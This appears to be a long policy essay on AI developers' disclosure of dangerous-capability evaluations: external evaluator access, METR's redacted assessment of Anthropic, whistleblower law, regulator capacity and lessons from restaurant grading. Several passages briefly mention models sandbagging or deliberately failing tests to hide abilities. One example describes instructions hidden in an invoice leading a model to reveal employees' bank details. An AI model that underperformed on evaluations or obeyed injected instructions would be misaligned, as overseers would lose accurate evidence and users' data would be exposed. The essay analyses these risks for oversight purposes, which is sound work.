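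The top overall grades have changed little. A Los Angeles Times article on Magzter reported that OpenAI and Anthropic shared the highest grade, C+, in December 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic kept its C+ and OpenAI received a C, level with Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI's score may have fallen only slightly, since eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives it as 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3 on the index's grading scale.

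The lower rankings changed more. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst grades possible. By July, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed overall.

The overall grade, like SaferAI's total, combines openness with other factors. Axios reports that the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier safety commitments. A company could lose marks for that while publishing more test results than before. The separate grades for information sharing and risk assessment, followed by the card for the particular model, are better guides to how much a company discloses about its tests.

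## Can anyone outside the developer check what is reported?

Even a detailed account of a test can mislead, because the developer chooses which test to run, how hard to try to get the model's best performance, and how to word the conclusion. A company that gave its model three attempts at each task instead of a hundred would probably report a lower score without writing anything false.

Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a staff survey about using the model. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the argument using some unpublished material. It found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR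 still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

### What an evaluator needs

External evaluators need access to the model, information about it, and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these into three levels of access.

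At Access Level 1, evaluators can send prompts to the model before release and read its answers and written reasoning. They can test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, and they can switch off the filters. They also get basic information about the training data and safeguards, and at least 20 business days. They can report any dangerous ability they find with confidence, but if they find none, they can conclude only that the model has no obvious problem, because they can try just a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. For example, if a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 200 times has an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^200).

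At Access Level 2, evaluators can also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. This lets them calculate how likely a given answer is without waiting for it to appear, although they have to know which answer to look for. They can also train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. If the model still fails after that, they have much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. The level includes a detailed description of the developer's own test methods.

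Access Level 3 gives evaluators more than 20 days and access to the model's internal workings and the developer's full test reports and transcripts. Evaluators can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). They can also check the developer's own results by comparing the published scores with the transcripts behind them, whereas evaluators at lower levels mostly produce a second result to compare with the developer's.

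Charnock and colleagues expect Level 3 access to give the most accurate results, but they knew of no external evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. The evidence for this expectation comes from models that anyone can download. They think developers could already offer Level 2 access safely.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define this in detail. Charnock and colleagues read Level 1 as the minimum, but they accept that others may interpret the Code differently. They also report that the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had less time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

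Developers can partly make up for giving outside evaluators little testing time by sharing more information with them. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR based its preliminary assessment mainly on this material, so it could cover far more than it had time to test. However, most of the scores it relied on were Anthropic's own.

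The main objection to deeper access is security. An evaluator that learns how to get past a model's filters holds information an attacker would want, and one that works with several developers could pass one developer's ideas to another. METR (2026), an evaluator, disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models and in May probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, or having evaluators work on site. These precautions take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

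### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders cannot check some claims by testing a model, such as claims about how much AI is speeding up a company's own research. The evidence for these is in the company's internal data and in what its staff know. The speedup matters for safety because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards for them.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts for a future model.

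METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions, so readers can see only part of the basis for them. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

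The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Someone with only these figures could believe that progress has barely sped up or that its pace has nearly tripled. To settle on a figure near two, they would have to trust METR's judgement of evidence it can't show.

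That trust has some basis. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed their minds. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers can't offer a better interpretation of evidence they haven't seen. Mowshowitz particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

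Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because the withheld details might help rivals build dangerous models sooner. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how many of them the safety argument would justify. The safety argument is a reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't explain why a regulator with secure systems shouldn't see the full text.

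METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

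The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a reader would have had no reason to question it. Only someone who had seen both versions could tell how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Those details could affect a decision. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

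### Who controls publication, and who pays

Even when an evaluator sees everything, the company may control what the public learns. METR has worked under several sets of terms in 2026. The earliest in the table below covered a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
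|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Remove its own non-public information, or withdraw without any announcement | Its own report, which no company had to approve, and whether removals mattered to the conclusions |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit METR's summary for the system card | A final text that METR had signed off, and the fact that Anthropic could edit it |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

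Companies' right to withdraw silently from the pilot was a serious weakness, because a company that expected a bad result could have left without readers ever knowing it had taken part. None of the four appears to have done so, but METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

METR can risk losing a developer's goodwill more easily than an evaluator that depends on developers' fees, because its income comes mainly from donations. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It has never accepted funding from frontier AI companies, and its policy is to refuse donations from their employees, but the companies do give it large amounts of free model use.

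But METR can't do this work without access, and the companies decide who gets it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition much more clearly than the operational one. It admitted that the need for good working relationships had affected the pilot, for example by making it slower to challenge redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

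According to the October announcement, Anthropic had also begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Working on site makes a leak less likely and lets evaluators see things they might not know to ask for. It also makes them more dependent on Anthropic's cooperation, since the company could presumably end the arrangement.

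### Employees as a source

A developer's staff know about tests the company never mentioned to an evaluator, and they can tell when a published summary leaves out an internal disagreement. Evaluators also rely on interviews with these employees. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can talk.

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

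The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a letter from the three, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in third-party monitors.

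Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about what to send or how. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing the policy and the messages. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. A developer could reduce this fear by agreeing with the evaluator on written rules for what staff may share, and by telling the evaluator if it disciplines anyone over those conversations.

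California's SB 53 would give an employee in this position limited help. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

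These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who happens to see an alarming transcript may not, and contractors do not. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or external evaluators such as METR. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a company can mislead the public about a test without clearly breaking a law.

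EU law protects more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. If an employer punishes someone after a protected report, the employer must prove that the punishment was not retaliation. The AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous reports. The directive protects people who go to the press only in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

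The directive has two limits. First, it protects reports about breaches of EU law, so a researcher who reports an accident in testing needs reasonable grounds to believe that the AI Act covers it, and whether the Act covers internal research is disputed. Second, the protections work through the national laws of EU countries, so someone employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use them against an American employer.

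### Which remedies would help

One remedy is to give evaluators a right to publish. None of the 12 companies SaferAI rated had even promised to let them write up their findings freely. METR's pilot shows that developers will accept a report they can't veto, at least if they can remove confidential details and can withdraw. A stronger agreement would let METR name any company that withdrew and would limit redactions to categories fixed in advance. Some developers might then refuse to take part, but if they refused publicly, outsiders would learn more than from a secret withdrawal.

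*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should also publish as much of their evidence as they can. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that if evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one the company chose for being friendly. She accepts that redactions will sometimes prevent full openness. Six weeks later, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence.

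When evidence must stay secret, the evaluator can state whether the redactions are misleading. METR already does part of this. In the pilot, it reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. In November, it warned readers that Anthropic had removed material that was important to METR's conclusions. But these statements depend on METR's judgement of what is important, and they may not cover evidence that a company never put in its report. In its updated review of the February risk report, METR noted that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind its claims.

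The statement would be more useful if the evaluator also said whether the hidden evidence as a whole makes the risk look higher or lower than the public evidence does. This would reveal almost nothing to a rival, and readers of the November assessment would have known whether to lean towards 1.1 or 2.9.

Accredited auditors could also check what developers report. Illinois will require annual independent audits. Accreditation could stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor. Financial auditing offers a model. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but since 2002 US law has barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the same clients, and a public board inspects their work.

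AI evaluators also lack anything comparable to the detailed accounting standards that financial auditors check against. Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of their models are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and that the methods for measuring this risk are unsettled. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an external evaluation, such as sufficient technical access, but it can't settle what the results mean. For now, accreditation would work best for narrow questions, such as whether a published score matches the test logs. An accredited auditor could have caught the miscounted survey answer, but accreditation wouldn't resolve the scientific dispute over whether a survey of that kind proves anything about catastrophic risk.

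Unlike private evaluators, governments can compel a company to answer. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. The AI Office already has such powers, and a developer can't end an official investigation by withdrawing. A regulator could read the redacted evidence and announce whether it supports the published conclusion, without revealing the evidence itself.

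That would work only if the regulator published its view, which US agencies have rarely done for American models. The regulator would also need staff who could judge the evidence. The AI Office already pays METR for technical help on loss-of-control risks, so it might need other experts to check METR's work independently.

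## Can recipients understand the results and act on them?

An accurate evaluation result protects nobody if its recipients can't use it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen policies that make organisations publish facts about their products or practices. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers.

The book explains such failures with an "action cycle", in which disclosure achieves little if any step fails. First, the information has to reach people when they are making a decision. They then have to understand it and act differently because of it. Finally, the organisation that disclosed it has to notice what they did and improve its product in response.

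Diners in Los Angeles can see a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window and eat somewhere else, and the owner soon notices the lost business. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) contrasts this with state laws on disclosing medical errors in American hospitals, which had failed at several of these steps. Only experts could reliably tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Most patients ignored the hospital report cards and relied on their doctors, friends and family. Many had no real choice of hospital because of where they lived or what their insurance covered.

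Results of dangerous capability evaluations are more like hospital error reports than restaurant grades, because they take expertise to interpret and many of the people at risk have no alternative to choose. But some recipients are much better able than others to understand the results and act on them.

### Regulators

A regulator can complete the cycle by ordering a company to change, provided it has the legal power, enough skilled staff and enough time.

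The EU's AI Office has had strong legal powers since August 2026, but not many people to use them. Before the powers began, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people. But a New York Times article from late September, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still put the safety unit at about 40, so either the new staff had not yet arrived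 or the 38 were the existing team.

METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. At that rate, 40 people working 44 weeks a year on nothing else could complete roughly 64 such studies, enough to cover 16 models a year if each model needed one study for each of four major risks. Anthropic alone announced at least five models in 2026. Most Model Reports need less work than METR's study, but the unit also has to investigate incidents and answer companies' questions.

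The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had €46.5 million in funding, while UK AISI had started with £100 million and more freedom from civil service rules. At least two of the office's staff had moved to UK AISI that year. A unit strong in cybersecurity may also need outside help to judge a biology result.

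In November 2026 three civil society groups wrote to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders, to ask for more capacity. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including what companies report about evaluation results and computing power, and they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with its stronger powers, up to fines and removal from the market. *Attachez vos ceintures*, by CeSIA, one of the three groups, explains that CeSIA had helped organise a letter in July asking the Commission to use its new powers.

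The November request is sensible because the power to demand a document doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether its contents are true. To check a score on a long cyber test, officials might need to run part of the test again. They would need access to the model, enough computing power, and people who know how to draw out the model's abilities. The Commission can get access by law, but it has to pay for the computing power and the people.

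Results may also arrive late, because the AI Office may not receive a Model Report until the model goes on sale. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-moving field. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that his colleague Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post". An official had said that OpenAI told the Commission privately beforehand. Both could be right if the Commission didn't tell Parliament.

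California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is far larger and has a much wider job. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gives it 1,914 positions and $3 billion, according to the California Senate. Those totals cover the whole agency, including its disaster work, and don't show how many people read AI developers' reports. None of its nine divisions is named for AI, although it oversees the state's cybersecurity centre.

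The office also gets less information than its European counterpart, because developers send it only summaries of their risk assessments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from a think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation and likes the law's narrowness, also warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless the office analyses and shares them in ways that improve regulators' understanding.

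### Companies that build on a model

A company choosing a model for its product can act on a result by buying a different model or adding safeguards. How useful the result is depends on the product.

Suppose a firm wants to use GPT-6 Astra to build an assistant for university laboratories. The model's biology results suggest that its refusals may hide some dangerous knowledge, so the firm would have good reason to verify its customers' identities and record their requests. It might also test whether the model refuses legitimate questions. A payroll company considering the same model would learn almost nothing useful from the biology results. It would care more about whether instructions hidden in an invoice could make the model reveal employees' bank details.

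Even the laboratory firm would struggle to choose between developers this way, because the developers' cards are hard to compare. The information also has to fit how the firm usually buys software. If its purchasing form covers only price, speed and data protection, the person filling it in may never open the card.

There is some evidence that documentation affects which models people choose. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. They then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding these cards was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads. This suggests that people notice documentation, but it doesn't show that they read the risk sections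 or chose safer models.

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Anamaria Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they worked through standard and interactive model cards for language models. Some were experts in machine learning or AI ethics, and others were analysts who used such models at work without formal training. The study found that non-experts needed careful design and guidance to make sense of a card, and that interactive features could help. The sample was small, and the models were much weaker than today's.

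Neither study tested whether buyers understand dangerous capability results. To test this directly, researchers could give purchasing managers two models with the same price and performance, vary the safety results in the cards, and record which model the managers chose and which safeguards they added. Researchers could also ask the managers what they thought the scores meant.

The last step of the cycle is also weak here. If the laboratory firm switches to another developer, the first developer sees that it has lost a customer but may not know why. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, recommend helping organisations understand why people's choices have changed. For example, a buyer could tell a developer that it lost the contract because test results were missing. In Europe, companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office if they think the model's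 provider has broken its duties, such as those on technical documentation or cybersecurity.

### People exposed to someone else's use

Most people can't avoid the risk that a stranger will misuse a model, and what they can do to protect themselves depends on the danger. Someone who hears that models have become much better at hacking can install updates promptly and keep offline copies of important files. But they can't repair a hospital's computers, and they can do even less about a pathogen someone else makes.

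Fung and colleagues list six conditions under which disclosure works best. Two are particularly hard to meet here. Users must have the will and ability to make better choices, and it must be acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. They illustrate the second condition with leaded petrol. Congress could have required labels showing the lead content and let drivers choose, but it banned leaded petrol because lead can cause serious neurological damage in children and labels would have left some communities more exposed than others.

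The same reasoning applies to a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, since users can't protect themselves by choosing a safer one. Publishing the result may help people demand a rule, but the rule would still be needed.

The public's main response is therefore political. In the US midterms of November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. This shows that worries about AI can affect votes, but not that voters had read or understood any evaluation results. In the EU, anyone can also use an official complaints tool to report a suspected breach within the AI Office's authority, but someone who has seen only a one-line summary of a test will struggle to tell whether there was a breach.

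People may overreact to a warning or ignore it if it gives them no clear action to take. Fung and colleagues note that people may overreact to reports of terrorism or infectious disease because they tend to exaggerate catastrophic risks. But the American public generally ignored a colour-coded terrorism alert that was hard to understand. A headline such as "model reaches Critical" could have either effect.

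The wording of a risk also seems to affect how well people understand it. In an experiment by David Budescu and colleagues (2009), members of the public read sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses phrases such as "very likely" for defined ranges of probability. Readers consistently took the phrases to mean something less extreme than the panel intended. If an AI developer said a catastrophe was "very unlikely", readers might similarly think it was more likely than the developer meant. Adding the numbers next to the words seemed to help in the climate experiment, but AI developers often lack a defensible number to give.

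### What a result can mislead a reader into thinking

A reader can understand every word of a card and still draw the wrong conclusion. The most common mistake is probably to think that a model can't do something because it failed a test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In a test on a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

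Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that tests can show the least a model can do, but not the most it can do. They accept that tests could in principle measure the risk of human misuse, if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. If a small team then found no dangerous abilities, that would be some reassurance about amateurs but little about a hostile state. They are more pessimistic about measuring the risk from AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might deliberately fail a test or use abilities its testers never found.

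A model's failure on a test can be strong evidence on its own if the test is good enough, so they go a little too far in denying this. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the test would miss the ability half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 33%. If it would miss the ability just 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 5%. Nobody knows the miss rate exactly, but an expert can estimate it better knowing what tools, time and attempts were allowed. If a card reports only the failure, readers can't tell these cases apart.

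Readers can also misjudge a score that is reported without a baseline. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the harder virology test. The test's designers found that expert virologists averaged only about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, even with internet access. Readers who saw only o3's score could easily think the model was bad at virology, because 44% would be a poor mark in most exams.

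The table gives some other conclusions that a reader might wrongly draw.

| Published result | Tempting conclusion | What the reader also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is below our threshold" | It is well below | How close it came, and how uncertain the measurement was |
| "It refused 98% of dangerous requests" | Misuse will be rare | How often a determined attacker gets past the safeguards |
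| "It solved 60% of our cyber tasks" | It would succeed in 60% of real attacks | How the tasks differ from defended systems |
| "It showed no warning signs" | The next model will be safe too | Whether the dangerous ability could appear without earlier signs |

Companies' judgements also shape results in ways that scores don't show. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that a developer has to decide what counts as safe, what would make an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Two companies could run the same test and reach opposite conclusions because they made these choices differently. She argues that the law doesn't currently require companies to disclose these as choices they made.

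### The case against relying on disclosure

Some scholars think better documents can't fix these problems. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is very common and very often fails. Their examples include loan documents, medical consent forms and the terms people accept when installing software. Most people don't read these documents, and many who do can't understand them well enough to make a better decision. Simpler wording helps less than reformers hope, because the decisions themselves are complicated. People also face so many disclosures that they couldn't read them all even if each one were good. Lawmakers keep adding more because doing so is easy and few people oppose it.

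This is a strong argument against expecting ordinary users to study system cards. It is a weaker argument against sending results to regulators or the makers of vulnerable software, who make such decisions as part of their job and have specialists to help.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside an algorithmic system is different from understanding it, and that neither gives people the power to change it. An organisation can also publish so much that the important parts are hard to find. If a company reveals a problem and nobody can make it respond, the public may only become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford add that transparency often leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves.

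Their argument about power applies even to expert recipients. An official who understands a report perfectly can't protect anyone if the law gives them no way to act. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, accepts much of this, listing limited understanding, companies that game the system and a lack of real choice among the obstacles to effective disclosure.

One reply is that most people don't need to read the results because others can interpret them on their behalf. Fung and colleagues point to stock analysts, who explain company accounts, and trade unions, which explain workplace hazards. In AI, Reed and colleagues acted as intermediaries when they supplied the human experts' scores missing from Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

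Insurers could be especially useful because they can give their customers a financial reason to act on a result. An insurer that covers 500 hospitals against cyberattacks could employ one specialist to follow evaluation results. If the specialist learned that models had become much faster at exploiting newly patched software flaws, the insurer could charge more to hospitals that took a month to install updates. Those hospitals would then have a reason to install updates sooner, even if nobody there had read a system card.

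But intermediaries have their own interests. An insurer has little reason to study pandemics if its policies exclude them, and a journalist may prefer an alarming score to a reassuring one. Researchers need funding for work that developers may not welcome. All of them are limited to what the developer publishes unless they get private access, which the developer can then decline to renew. Intermediaries therefore help most when the public material is detailed enough to check and someone has a steady reason to check it.

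A hospital manager could ask an AI model to summarise a long card and pick out the parts relevant to medical records. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a later chapter of *Full Disclosure*, argues that information technology can help at each step of the action cycle but can't remove the political and economic obstacles to disclosure. An AI summary could explain a score, but it couldn't supply a baseline that the developer never published or give the hospital more staff to install updates. The manager would also have reason to be careful about using a developer's own model to judge that developer's card.

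### Which remedies would help

Layered summaries mainly help people understand a result. Fung and colleagues recommend simple grades or charts for readers in a hurry, with the underlying facts available to anyone who wants more. A good first page for a system card would give the conclusion for each danger, the scores with and without safeguards, a human baseline and the main reason the conclusion might be wrong. A single grade would be easier to read but worse, because a strong result on cyber safeguards could hide a weak one on biology.

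Fixed formats make results easier to compare. A California Legislature analysis notes that SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for developers' disclosures, so two companies can publish very different documents and both comply. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. Using it, one company might record that it stopped testing when scores levelled off, and another that it stopped because the release date had arrived. A regulator would then know to question the second company.

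A format can also become outdated. Fung and colleagues warn of "a tyranny of outdated benchmarks" and recommend regular, well-funded reviews. This is a serious risk in AI because models quickly reach top scores on old tests. Standardizing the questions developers must answer, such as how they drew out the model's abilities, would be safer than standardizing the tests they must run.

Naming a contact takes little effort and helps recipients both act on results and correct them. A hospital that receives a warning needs to know whom to ask whether its own systems are affected, and a researcher who spots an error in a card needs to reach someone who can correct it. Developers could add a named contact to each card and publish any corrections so that other readers see them. This would still achieve little if the contact had no authority to get anything changed.

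The best answer to Ananny and Crawford is a rule that sets in advance the required response to certain results. Such a rule would protect the public even if they didn't understand the test. Fung and colleagues observe that disclosure gives companies an ambiguous signal and leaves them to decide how to react, whereas a binding standard specifies what they must do. For example, a rule could require a developer to fix a model's biology safeguards before release if an independent tester gets past them within a set number of hours.

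On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for baseline safety standards that the state would set itself, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but the state has already passed two laws that could supply some of the testers. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors.

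A rule that requires a response when a model scores above a threshold may block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through if the threshold is badly chosen. A company that faces a delay if its model scores highly also has a reason not to test it thoroughly, so someone else should run or check the test. And regulators will not foresee every danger, so they would still need the power to respond to a result that no rule covers.

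Defenders can make the same sort of commitment without waiting for a law. A hospital group could decide now to cut its deadline for installing urgent updates from 30 days to seven the next time a closed model passes a particular simulated attack. It could commit to making the change within four months of that result, the shortest time UK AISI's estimates suggest a downloadable model might take to catch up. Its managers would agree the budget and staffing beforehand, so they would only need to know whether the model had passed.

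## Does having to disclose make developers safer or only more guarded?

Laws that make AI developers report evaluation results are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. But economists have studied what happened when governments made restaurants, surgeons and factories publish information about themselves. The published figures improved in all three cases, though it is much less clear that the public became safer.

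### Restaurants, surgeons and factories

For years Los Angeles County inspected restaurants without making them show diners the results. In January 1998, two months after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county introduced letter grades for restaurant windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose by about 5%. Hygiene had previously made no difference to a restaurant's revenue, but restaurants with an A now took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

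The hospital figures mattered most, because scores can also rise if inspectors become more lenient. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that those figures don't support the conclusion. A salmonella outbreak, mainly from one large egg ranch, had peaked in Southern California in about 1994. As it faded, illness fell across the region, whether or not a county had introduced grades. In 1998 salmonella rates fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other southern counties and found much the same "effect", although none of them had changed its grading policy.

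Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of the south, but suggested that the policy might have influenced nearby counties. Ho and colleagues answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removes any evidence of an effect. Their argument is stronger, since grade cards in Los Angeles restaurants are unlikely to have prevented as much illness in San Diego as in Los Angeles. They didn't re-examine the revenue figures, so the evidence that diners responded to the grades still stands. But the evidence that the grades protected anyone's health is now weak, and Fung and colleagues had used them as their model of successful disclosure.

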